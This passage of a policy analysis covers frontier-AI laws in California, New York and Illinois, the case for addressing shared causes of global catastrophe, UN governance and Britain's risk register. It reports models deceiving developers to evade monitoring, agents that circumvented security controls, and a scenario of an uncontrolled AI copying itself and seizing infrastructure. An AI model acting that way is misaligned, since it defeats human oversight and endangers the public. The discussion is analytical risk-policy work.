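California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of the three. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, and how it protects model weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run the model. The framework must also cover models used only internally. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and normally sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids false statements about catastrophic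 risk.

The law does not specify how safe a model must be. According to an official analysis for the California Assembly, the bill set no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company with a weak framework could therefore comply by describing it honestly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach because early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave people unprotected, while mandatory disclosure is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (Bailey, 2026), published by AEI, reaches a similar conclusion because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

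New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) closely follows California's law but shortens the reporting deadline. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code page, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

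The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, adds annual audits. An earlier version of California's bill also included them, according to another analysis for the California Assembly, but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of their report within 30 days of receiving it. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that auditors must assess "substantial compliance" and the company's internal controls. They can therefore catch a company that breaks its own rules, but a company with lax rules might still pass.

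The reporting duties have a larger gap. Most types of "critical safety incident" qualify only if someone has died or been injured, or if a catastrophic risk has already led to harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes the lawyer Goli Mahdavi on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, circumvented security controls and compromised another organisation's infrastructure. If nobody was hurt and the agents did not deceive their developer, an event like this might not be reportable in any of the three states. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare for them to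 learn enough from, and the same reasoning applies to AI.

The penalties are small. Only California's attorney general can seek them, and the maximum is $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). That is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and a much smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. Bad publicity and the prospect of stricter laws probably matter more to these companies.

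Congress could also override the state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, June 2026) described a draft by members of both parties that would do so for three years. It also reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. According to Newsweek, nobody had formally introduced the draft by December.

Like DNA screening, AI regulation relies on a small pool of experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Governments need people who understand the technology, but many of those people will at some point work for the companies being regulated.

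### When there may be no recovery

AI poses the hardest problem for the all-hazards approach, because general preparation might be useless in the worst case. Emergency plans assume that the hazard will end. Ash settles, an epidemic burns out, and the survivors rebuild with what they have stored. An advanced AI system outside human control might not go away. If it were more capable than the people trying to stop it, and its goals conflicted with theirs, it could copy itself to other computers and work around each countermeasure. Waiting in a shelter would not outlast the threat. A continuity plan would be little help if the system controlled the communications that government depends on, and the system could seize or destroy food reserves. Recovery would be impossible, leaving the other two paths that Baum and Barrett describe, extinction or survival without recovery.

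A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which GiveWell cites through Bostrom, shows why this matters so much to people concerned with the long term. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than that between the first and second, because extinction would also end a civilisation that might otherwise last a very long time. On this view, stores, shelters and backup systems are most valuable for keeping a near-total disaster from becoming total. They cannot do that if losing control of AI leads directly to extinction.

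The argument also changes the arithmetic. Let *r* be AI's share of expected losses, and suppose that a general measure cuts every other hazard by *g* but does nothing about AI. It saves *g* × (1 − *r*), while a specialised measure that cuts the risk from AI by *s* saves *s* × *r*, so the general measure is better only if

*g* / *s* > *r* / (1 − *r*)

If AI accounts for half of expected losses, the general measure must be more effective than the specialised one. If AI accounts for 80 per cent, the general measure must be more than four times as effective. If AI accounts for 20 per cent, it need only be slightly more than a quarter as effective. People who disagree only about *r* can therefore reach opposite conclusions.

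Some commentators think the danger is close. The AI writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, says that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own development, could well be less than a year away. Mowshowitz supports SB 27, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, but would have thought such a bill too risky to endorse a year earlier. It would limit the computing power companies use for AI research and delay the use of new models in that research, and could also cap how fast capabilities grow. In Newsweek, Sneha Revanur of the advocacy group Encode AI Action warns that AI accidents could soon become the leading cause of death, and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants governments to define a safe frontier for AI development in law in 2027. Revanur is campaigning for legislation and Suleyman runs a developer, so neither is disinterested.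 Ziosi and co-authors are more cautious. They expect AI incidents to become more frequent and more serious, but describe recursive self-improvement as a potential challenge and the pace of development as profoundly uncertain.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think people can keep control of it through familiar means such as auditing, monitoring and cybersecurity, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risk. They published this before the past year's advances in AI's ability to do mathematics and write code. Slow adoption elsewhere in the economy also might not slow an AI company that uses its models for its own research.

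The no-recovery argument assumes that people lose control of a system, that they fail to regain it, and that the system can defeat organised human resistance. There is no reliable estimate of how likely any of these is. The argument can still matter for policy, because if there is a substantial chance that it is right, a government with excellent stockpiles but no means of preventing loss of control is neglecting one of the largest risks it faces.

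### What general capabilities could still do

Most of the AI disasters that the state laws describe would leave survivors who need emergency services. If someone used a model to help make a biological weapon, hospitals would need staff, protective equipment and vaccines for the resulting epidemic, regardless of AI's role. If a model attacked the electricity grid, cities would need the same backup power as after a solar storm. Even if a model evaded control, engineers might be able to stop it by isolating the affected computers and restoring clean copies of the data, provided that they could still communicate and that someone had the authority to shut the machines down. Proposals in Australia to bring AI data centres under emergency powers follow from this possibility.

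General measures may also reduce the chance of the worst case. A system trying to gain power would presumably exploit insecure networks and automated infrastructure, so manual controls and separate backup systems would give people more time to notice and respond. These measures might not be enough against a much more capable opponent. The benefit against AI in the formula is then small rather than zero, which strengthens the case for the general measure somewhat, but not enough if *r* is very high.

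California and Illinois already combine the two approaches, because their specialised laws send incident reports to the agencies that handle earthquakes, fires and floods. The reporting portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts confidential reports from companies and the public. An emergency office has round-the-clock staff and contacts with hospitals and utilities, but probably few people who can judge whether a model deceived its developer. New York chose a financial regulator, which is used to supervising large companies but would not run the response to a disaster.

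Specialised rules can miss dangers that fall between subjects. All three laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk. If the military relied on an AI system that mistook a satellite failure for the start of a nuclear attack, none of the laws would be likely to cover the danger. The exclusion is understandable because states have little power over national defence, but someone still needs to examine the risk.

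Specialists do sometimes cover such gaps. According to 王, worry that AI would make dangerous pathogens easier to produce was part of the background to the new DNA policy, and the state AI laws address the same combination by regulating AI. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* reports that in October 2026 the fund gave $100,000 for dialogues and exercises on AI and nuclear risk, and $80,000 for work on how a conflict in space could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. But people had already recognised these connections, and a broad assessment is still more likely to find new ones.

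### How funders divide their money

Philanthropic funders have mostly specialised by hazard. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* has one portfolio for nuclear weapons and great-power conflict, one for AI and one for biosecurity. A fourth, "experimental" portfolio covers work that doesn't fit the others, including forecasting and resilience across hazards. Founders Pledge has a separate programme for climate change. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also has separate programmes for AI and biosecurity.

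Founders Pledge estimates philanthropic spending on catastrophic biological risks at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and spending on unofficial diplomacy between the United States and its rivals at only $1 million to $4 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers a whole field and the other a single activity, and neither measures the danger of the hazards. A funder may reasonably give more to a smaller risk if other donors neglect it or if good projects are available. Founders Pledge gives neglect as one of its reasons for funding diplomacy.

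Founders Pledge's own fund is small. In 2024 it received $5.1 million and granted $2.1 million to 12 organisations and projects, according to *Reducing global risks*. Much of the money went to work on cooperation between great powers, which Founders Pledge considers a precondition for managing transformative technology safely. Although the portfolios are named after hazards, this reasoning concerns a shared cause of several risks. Its donors have also paid for a free DNA screening tool, which is a specialised project, and for the launch of Global Shield, which covers all hazards.

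GiveWell's account suggests that evidence was not the reason funders divided the work by hazard. In 2014 GiveWell had no strong view on whether it was more effective to work on particular risks or across risks, and it listed the choice among its questions for further investigation. It felt it understood somewhat better what philanthropy could achieve on individual risks, and it had already published separate investigations of seven hazards, from asteroids to antibiotic resistance. AI was not one of the seven, though GiveWell mentioned "intelligent machines" as a conceivable threat. A funder that gave only to work on those seven would have missed the hazard that now most worries many people in the field.

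Dividing grants by hazard for convenience is reasonable, because grantmakers have to tell good projects from bad ones, and a biologist can do that far better for vaccine research than for arms control. Organisations that work on all hazards are harder to compare, because their successes are laws and plans whose value may not become clear for decades. But this arrangement can reinforce itself. A foundation with a biologist, a nuclear analyst and an AI researcher will receive many proposals in those fields and few about grain reserves, and may conclude that little in food security is worth funding.

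## The case for addressing shared causes and global governance

Specialists and all-hazards planners both begin with a list of hazards. A third group of researchers thinks such lists omit the process that turns a limited shock into a worldwide one, which they consider the most important part of a global catastrophe. The rice crisis of 2007–08 shows this process on a small scale. The world price of rice roughly tripled within months, although no major rice harvest had failed. India restricted exports to protect its own consumers, Vietnam and other exporters did the same, and importers such as the Philippines bought heavily for fear of worse to come. Each government's precautions gave others more reason to worry. A planner working through a list of hazards would probably not have anticipated the price rise, because no drought, flood or war explains it.

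### How a shock grows

A little arithmetic shows why these researchers care more about spread than about the first event. Suppose that each failure in a system causes, on average, *m* further failures. A shock that breaks 10 things then breaks another 10*m*, then 10*m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the total is

10 / (1 − *m*)

The total is 20 failures when *m* is 0.5, 50 when it is 0.8 and 100 when it is 0.9. Reducing *m* from 0.9 to 0.8 therefore halves the damage, just as halving the original shock would. If *m* reaches 1, the failures continue until someone intervenes or little is left to break, and the size of the original shock hardly matters.

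Most policy on particular hazards tries to make the first shock smaller or rarer. Policy on shared causes tries to lower *m*, which helps with any shock that enters the system, including one that nobody has thought of. However, real systems have no single *m*, and its value probably rises under stress. Governments also cannot lower it just by cutting connections, because the ships that spread a shortage also bring relief. Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge a similar trade-off. They think decentralised systems may often be more robust, but that having more local points of failure could overwhelm the capacity to respond.

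### The UN-linked report on escalation

Four organisations worked on the 2023 report by Stauffer and colleagues: the UN's disaster risk office, the International Science Council (a global association of scientific bodies), CSER at Cambridge, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance. The Simon Institute, a Geneva organisation that tries to improve how international institutions handle long-term risks, also paid for the literature review and survey behind the report.

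The team started with a UN catalogue of 302 hazards, from floods to pesticides, and asked specialists which could escalate into a global catastrophe, defined mainly as the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population. It used 254 responses and ranked the hazards by how far respondents agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while 38 thought flash floods could and 39 thought they could not. The team dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses, and discussed its approach and results with experts in two online meetings.

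The ten hazards with the most agreement were volcanic gases, deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms, nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, failures of internet-connected devices, international armed conflict, and environmental damage from war. Respondents pointed out that the catalogue lacked climate change and AI, which the report treats as processes that create or worsen other hazards.

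Agreement among specialists is a poor measure of danger. This method would rank a hazard that all five respondents considered capable of escalating above one that 95 out of 100 did. This may be why the list includes algal blooms but not asteroids, even though asteroids are in the catalogue. The authors say the list is not exhaustive and use it mainly to find out what escalating hazards have in common. They match each shared trait with a weakness in government and a past disaster that exposed that weakness.

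| Trait of the hazard | Weakness in government | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| Grows exponentially | Poor preparation | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–16 |
| Affects the whole world | Authority stops at borders | Covid-19 |
| Cascades across sectors | Poor coordination | Fukushima, 2011 |
| Changes society irreversibly | Rigid institutions | Financial crisis, 2007–08 |
| Exceeds the capacity to respond | Overwhelmed services | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
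| Erodes trust | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Is uncertain and complex | Difficulty deciding with poor information | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Belongs to several governments | Unclear responsibility | European migrant crisis, 2015–16 |
| Has technological origins | Rules lag behind technology | H5N1 influenza research, 2011 |
| Is new | Attention to past threats only | Chernobyl, 1986 |

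Some of these traits follow from how the team chose the hazards. Specialists asked which hazards could cause a global catastrophe will naturally pick ones with global effects. The team also accepts that not every hazard on its list has technological origins; volcanoes, for example, do not. Comparing the ten with hazards that do not escalate would have been more informative, because a trait found in both groups can't explain why only some hazards escalate.

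Exponential growth is probably the most useful trait for planners, because it lets them estimate how much harm a delay would do. The West African Ebola outbreak reached more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths after the World Health Organization and the affected countries were slow to recognise it. If an outbreak doubles every three weeks, starting the response nine weeks late means dealing with eight times as many cases.

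The report therefore recommends looking for "circuit-breaker" actions that slow or stop escalation, and building them into existing contingency plans. It gives no examples, but stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since the 1987 crash. Trading stops automatically when prices fall by a set amount, which gives frightened investors time to think before their selling causes more selling. Grain exporters could apply the same principle by agreeing in advance to consult for ten days before banning exports.

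Stauffer and colleagues also think that central parts of government should probably take charge of global catastrophic risks, because emergency agencies already have enough to do. American law instead gives the main duties to the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA. Like specialists, Stauffer and colleagues want governments to concentrate on the few hazards that could escalate furthest, but they also share all-hazards planners' expectation that measures against one hazard will help against others.

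In 2025, Sundaram and Mani, who also co-wrote the report on escalation, published a review of the field that the UN office and the International Science Council had commissioned as background for it. Their review follows an earlier history by Beard and Torres, which divides research on existential risk into three overlapping waves. Scientists worried by their own discoveries, above all nuclear physicists, led the first wave. They usually traced a simple chain of causes, such as war leading to firestorms, then soot, then famine. Philosophers led the second wave, and Bostrom's work dominated it. The third wave draws on many disciplines and treats catastrophe as arising within complex, highly connected systems. The report on escalation belongs to this third wave.

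### What experts and officials worry about

A horizon scan is a structured search for new or overlooked problems. The journal *One Earth* published one on global catastrophic risk in November 2026, led by Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of Cambridge. Florian Jehn, who sat on the panel, describes the method in *What could go wrong?* from Existential Crunch. In 2024, a group of 32 scientists proposed 96 global issues that they thought were receiving too little attention. They then cut the list to the 15 that most of them considered important.

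The use of AI in nuclear weapons systems ranked first in the scan, according to Cremades (2026), another of its authors. AI could speed up decisions, reduce human oversight and give hackers a new way in. Deficits in state capacity ranked second. These arise when debt, distrust and instability leave governments less able to provide services or respond to a disaster. The rest of the top five were cascading failures in the food system, mass displacement caused by climate change, and doubt about how much carbon the oceans will keep absorbing. Surveillance states, collisions between satellites, and the loss of major trading hubs ranked lower.

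Cremades counts five issues centred on AI and six on climate change, and notes that nearly all of them depend on whether institutions can respond. He concludes that governments that address threats one at a time will keep facing new ones with the same causes, whereas work on state capacity, food systems and AI governance would protect against many at once.

The scan supports only part of that conclusion. It links the 15 issues through shared categories such as food security. Extreme heat and the loss of a trading hub both threaten food supplies, but they could require quite different measures, such as heat-tolerant crops for the first and alternative ports for the second. The ranking is also a poor guide to the relative size of familiar risks, because the panel was looking for neglected ones. An ordinary influenza pandemic is missing from the list, but this does not mean it matters less than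 satellite collisions.

Other panels have reached different conclusions. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) asked experts to rate 40 risks through a Delphi survey, in which participants typically revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The experts judged three risks to be potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and the loss of power by humans. The results of such surveys evidently depend heavily on which experts are chosen and how the question is worded.

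For its 2026 *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations surveyed 1,300 stakeholders in 155 countries about their perceptions of 28 risks. Respondents rated inaction on climate change as the most important. Concern about AI and other frontier technologies rose sharply, while the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks fell more than that of any other risk. About 36 per cent of respondents expected a large-scale war within a year. Respondents considered joint action by governments the most effective response to global risks.

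The 36 per cent figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of war. If every respondent put the chance at 40 per cent, none of them would expect a war, yet the danger would be enormous. The fall in concern about pandemics is just as hard to interpret. Covid-19 has receded, but in the same year the American government was worried enough about dangerous pathogens to tighten its rules on synthetic DNA. The survey does measure attention, which is useful to know because attention affects budgets. A risk that officials are thinking about less may need advocates more than one that already alarms them.

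The results of these surveys also depend on the question asked. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), geoeconomic confrontation ranked first among the risks for 2026, chosen by 18 per cent of respondents, followed by armed conflict between states at 14 per cent. This is consistent with the UN result, because a person can consider climate inaction the most important risk and still expect trade conflict to cause the next crisis.

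### Gaps in international governance

International institutions cover catastrophic risks unevenly. In a 2020 paper, Boyd and Wilson searched the UN's digital library and found that nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of explicit mentions of existential risk, according to Existential Crunch. AI, synthetic biology and supervolcanoes hardly appeared. Boyd and Wilson proposed a UN body for each major existential threat and another to coordinate them. The imbalance has since lessened for AI, because the General Assembly created a scientific panel on it in 2025.

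Rhodes and Kemp looked at treaties and institutions. They found clusters of rules on nuclear weapons, biological and chemical weapons, climate change and pandemics, although they doubted that many of these rules worked well. They found mostly gaps for supervolcanic eruptions, solar geoengineering, catastrophic uses of AI and much of ecological collapse. They proposed tail risk treaties and wanted researchers to look for agreements that would address several risks or causes together. They also thought a coordinating body for the whole UN system could be useful if action on one risk made another worse.

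The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financier László Szombatfalvy founded in 2012, mainly promotes better global governance. In its latest annual report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025) discuss climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. They all call for better global governance, which is unsurprising given the foundation's focus. According to a summary by the World Academy of Art and Science, they want international institutions to be better connected, more legitimate and more inclusive. Few governments would object to these aims, and it would be hard to tell whether a government had met them.

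The report also compares asteroids with climate tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which a change, such as the loss of an ice sheet, largely sustains itself. It rates tipping points as the greater risk, but only asteroids have a coordinated international response. That response was tested publicly in January 2025, when the International Asteroid Warning Network issued a notice about 2024 YR4, an object the size of a large building. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032 had passed 1 per cent, the network's agreed level for a warning. The estimate rose to about 3 per cent and then fell almost to zero as astronomers refined the orbit. Everyone involved knew beforehand what would trigger the warning and who would issue it.

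No institution has a comparable duty for tipping points. Volcanoes are also neglected. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater at one in six per century, and found no global fund devoted to preparing for one. Asteroid monitoring is a limited guide to handling climate tipping points, because it is cheap and threatens no industry, while preventing tipping points means burning much less coal, oil and gas. Governments know about that danger but disagree about who should pay, and better links between institutions would not settle that disagreement.

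International cooperation is also becoming harder. The World Economic Forum sees growing evidence that the rules-based international order is in decline. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, the Global Governance Forum's commentary on the foundation's report, warns that states fall back on short-term self-interest, which weakens the reciprocity that cooperation needs. Advocates of global governance therefore depend on trust, and they regard the loss of that trust as a cause of catastrophe.

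### The UN emergency platform

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an emergency platform in *Our Common Agenda* (2021) and detailed it in a 2023 policy brief. The platform would be a set of procedures, not a permanent organisation. If a shock affected many countries and several sectors at once, the Secretary-General would convene governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and others for a limited period. Participants would agree on what each would contribute. The same procedures would apply to a pandemic, a cyberattack, an accident in space or something nobody had foreseen, which made the platform an all-hazards instrument.

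The UN had improvised during Covid-19 and again when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted food and fuel supplies, and Guterres wanted to avoid doing so in future crises. The platform would have had no power over governments, but some governments feared it would give the Secretary-General too much discretion, intrude on their sovereignty or duplicate the work of existing agencies.

Those objections largely prevailed. In September 2024, UN members adopted the Pact for the Future, a political agreement that is not legally binding. Early drafts provided for the platform, but members dropped the name from the final text and asked the Secretary-General to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response to complex global shocks. He must do so within his existing authority, in consultation with member states and without duplicating other bodies. Under the Pact, armed conflict does not in itself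 count as such a shock, although its effects across several sectors might matter. A nuclear war would presumably have such effects, but governments could lose days arguing about whether it qualified.

It is hard to say how much the world lost by not having the platform, since the Secretary-General can still call a meeting without one, and did so in 2022. The platform's procedures might have been most valuable for bringing grain exporters together in the first week of a crisis, before one country's export ban led others to impose their own, but they would not have addressed the causes of the shock.

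### Whose values, and whose methods?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field from within, arguing that its most influential work rested on a "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines three ideas: that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits, that more happy lives make a better world, and that the distant future matters enormously. Few people hold all three. Cremer and Kemp objected that these values had shaped supposedly neutral definitions. If "existential risk" means the loss of humanity's potential, one has to decide what that potential is before deciding what threatens it. Sundaram and Mani cite Bostrom's inclusion of ageing among global catastrophic risks as an example.

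Their second complaint was about method. They argued that the field concentrated on dramatic hazards, gave too little attention to vulnerability, exposure and how societies respond, and relied on speculative probability estimates. *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* raises a similar concern about forecasts of rare events, and recommends adding qualitative methods that explore a wider range of futures.

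The third complaint was political. Measures against extinction can require serious sacrifices, such as accepting intrusive surveillance to stop someone building a weapon. Cremer and Kemp did not think a small, unrepresentative group of scholars and donors should decide how much freedom other people give up. They wanted a more diverse group of researchers and more democratic deliberation about which risks to accept.

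Authorship data support the charge that the field is narrow. Sundaram and Mani found that authors in the United States and Britain contributed to 64.8 per cent of the published literature, compared with 3.4 per cent for South America and 1.1 per cent for Africa. They searched only in English, which exaggerates the gap, but they knew of no institution in Asia or Africa devoted explicitly to these risks. Much of the field's work circulates as online posts or shared documents, where outsiders are less likely to find or challenge it.

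Defenders of the field can reply that its practical case no longer depends on the controversial values. Shulman and Thornley base their case on ordinary cost-benefit analysis for people alive today, and the American statute defines existential risk as human extinction, without any theory of human potential. The field's subject matter has also broadened. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2024) grouped papers by shared references. Sundaram and Mani list the resulting clusters, which include climate change, governance, and resilience and food security, but still include transhumanism.

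The complaint about method is harder to answer, partly because the alternatives have the same problem. Cremer and Kemp co-wrote the horizon scan's 2024 preprint, and the scan gives causes and institutions the prominence they had called for. But it still depends on the judgement of 32 experts and, unlike even a bad numerical forecast, it has no probabilities that anyone could later check and correct.

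More democracy would not necessarily produce more caution, because voters have short horizons and find rare events hard to imagine. Public deliberation is better suited to deciding which sacrifices are acceptable than to estimating wheat yields after a nuclear war. Some plans for global governance are also open to objection on democratic grounds, since many UN members are not democracies and the five countries that can veto Security Council resolutions are the five that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers.

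### Can governments legislate against causes?

An official might reasonably ask what a law against geopolitical competition would require. The researchers also list economic growth, technological progress and distrust as causes, and no ministry is responsible for any of these. They rarely estimate how much a given policy would weaken a cause, or how much that would reduce the risk. A cause that contributes to every risk can justify almost any policy, so legislators need a narrower target.

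National governments also have nearly all the money and legal power. The UN's regular budget for 2025 was about $3.7 billion, which the American federal government spends in roughly five hours. Adding peacekeeping and most of the work of UN agencies, which that budget leaves out, brings the total to tens of billions of dollars a year, or a few days of American federal spending. Only states can tax, ration food, close a laboratory or order a company to shut down a machine.

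Some shared causes become manageable when governments break them into specific decisions. In June 2022, members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which addresses the issue that came first in the horizon scan. Neither agreement needed a new global authority, but both are limited. The trade agreement does not protect commercial shipments and lets countries safeguard their own food supplies, while the nuclear statement has no means of verification.

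State capacity, second in the scan, is mostly a national matter. A government can hire engineers, repair its tax system and train people to run a rationing scheme without any other country's agreement. An all-hazards planner would want these things too, so the two approaches may lead to much the same national budget.

They differ more over risks that spread through other governments' decisions. A country that imports most of its grain cannot prevent export bans through a national plan, but its preparations may still help its neighbours. A government with full granaries has less reason to ban exports or buy in a panic, so a national reserve can lower *m* for everyone. This only works if the government fills the granaries in good years. If it starts buying after the harvest has failed, it pushes up the price and gives another government a reason to ban exports.

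## Can governments assess extreme risks?

Governments need to decide which emergencies to prepare for before they can decide, for example, how much grain to store. Many do this through a national risk assessment. Advocates request these assessments more often than any other policy tool, partly because they are cheap and partly because ministers rarely pay for protection against dangers missing from official documents. But the method was developed for floods, storms and terrorist attacks, and it may not work for events that nobody alive has seen.

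### How Britain builds its risk register

Britain keeps its full assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, secret. It publishes another version, the National Risk Register, mainly for businesses, charities and emergency planners. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), came out on 14 July and has 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and eight are linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026). The previous edition, *National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2025), had 89 risks in nine themes.

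In the UK, officials ask experts inside and outside government which risks to assess. The lead department for each risk then assesses it using a common method, and independently chaired panels of scientific and technical experts review the results, according to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The review matters because the department that scores a risk is usually the one that would be held responsible for being unprepared.

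For each risk, the department writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of the event that it considers plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 edition used the same rule. The pandemic scenario assumes that half the population falls ill. In 2023 the government also assumed that 4 per cent of those with symptoms would need hospital treatment and 2.5 per cent would die. In a country of 67 million, that would mean 1.34 million hospital patients and about 840,000 deaths. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, considered these figures too low and too close to those for influenza. A disease that killed 10 per cent of those with symptoms would cause 3.35 million deaths, but planners would prepare for it only if they judged it plausible.

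The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood score covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious threats such as cyberattacks, because these threats change faster. The impact score covers seven kinds of harm, including damage to human welfare, essential services, the economy and the international order, and it reflects the most severe of them.

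An impact scale that stops at 5 is a problem for catastrophic risk. Suppose one event has a 10 per cent chance of killing 2,000 people and another has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 20 million. If both score 5 for impact, the first looks worse because it is more likely, even though its expected toll is 200 deaths and the second's is 20,000. In the 2026 edition, the loss of drinking water and a pandemic from an unknown pathogen both have the top impact score, so the scores don't show how much worse one would be than the other.

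Finally, the government plots the scores on a grid and publishes most of them, though it leaves out some highly sensitive subjects. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did. England's 38 local resilience forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, write risk registers for their own areas.

The assessors revise their assessment between editions. They raised the impact rating of a water failure to 5 after further analysis suggested much greater effects on essential services. Several other changes followed recent events. The global IT outage of July 2024 led to a new entry on digital failure, reported cyberattacks on water companies led to another, and the assessors used the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to revise the power-cut scenario. Studying recent events is a sensible way to learn about outages, but the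 assessors can't learn much this way about catastrophes that have no recent example.

### AI, nuclear war and volcanoes in the register

AI has no scored entry of its own in the register. The British government separates acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over years. It classes AI as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks with a different method. Departments must also show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, so AI appears in the register indirectly. For example, AI could make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

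Jarvis (2026), *Artificial Intelligence*, is a minister's written answer to a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister replied that AI was already listed among the chronic risks and that a separate AI risk register dealt with loss of control. The guide published in July 2026 still classes AI as a chronic risk.

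The classification suits job losses and the slow spread of convincing fake videos. It suits loss of control less well, because a system that escaped its developer might do most of its damage within days, and officials would need to know who could order a shutdown. A separate register may cover loss of control thoroughly, but it doesn't put that risk on the same scale as pandemics and blackouts, and that comparison is the main purpose of a national assessment.

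Entry 65 in the guide is "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies", which the government places in the second-highest impact band with a likelihood of 1 to 5 per cent. Separate entries cover attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and conventional attacks on Britain or a NATO ally. The guide has no example of a nuclear war in which Britain is a target. The classified assessment may well include one, since the government withholds sensitive risks from the public version, but food companies and councils can't use it to plan because they aren't allowed to read it.

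The most detailed public scenario for volcanoes is the Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption* from 2023, in which a large ash cloud and unfavourable weather cause major disruption to aviation in Britain and Europe, much as an Icelandic eruption did in 2010. That scenario helps airports prepare, but an eruption like Tambora's would affect Britain mainly through harvests and food prices, and Britain imports roughly two-fifths of its food. Switzerland's civil protection office, BABS, does mention in its dossier on foreign eruptions that sulphur gases can temporarily cool the whole planet. The British guide's list of the most significant risks doesn't include a volcanic eruption.

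### Two years, five years or thirty

If an event has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An annual risk of 0.2 per cent comes to about 0.4 per cent over two years, 1 per cent over five and 5.8 per cent over thirty. Stauffer and colleagues give a similar risk for an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater, with a one-in-six chance per century, or 0.18 per cent a year.

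The same formula converts Britain's likelihood bands into chances over thirty years, if the risks stay constant.

| Score | Likelihood in the register | Thirty-year equivalent, accidents and natural hazards | Thirty-year equivalent, malicious threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 1.2% | Below 3% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1.2–5.9% | 3–14% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 5.9–26% | 14–54% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 26–82% | 54–99% |
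| 5 | Above 25% | Above 82% | Above 99% |

A pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4, which means it is somewhere between quite possible and very likely over a working lifetime. Even at the bottom of its band, the probability of nuclear miscalculation is about 6 per cent over thirty years.

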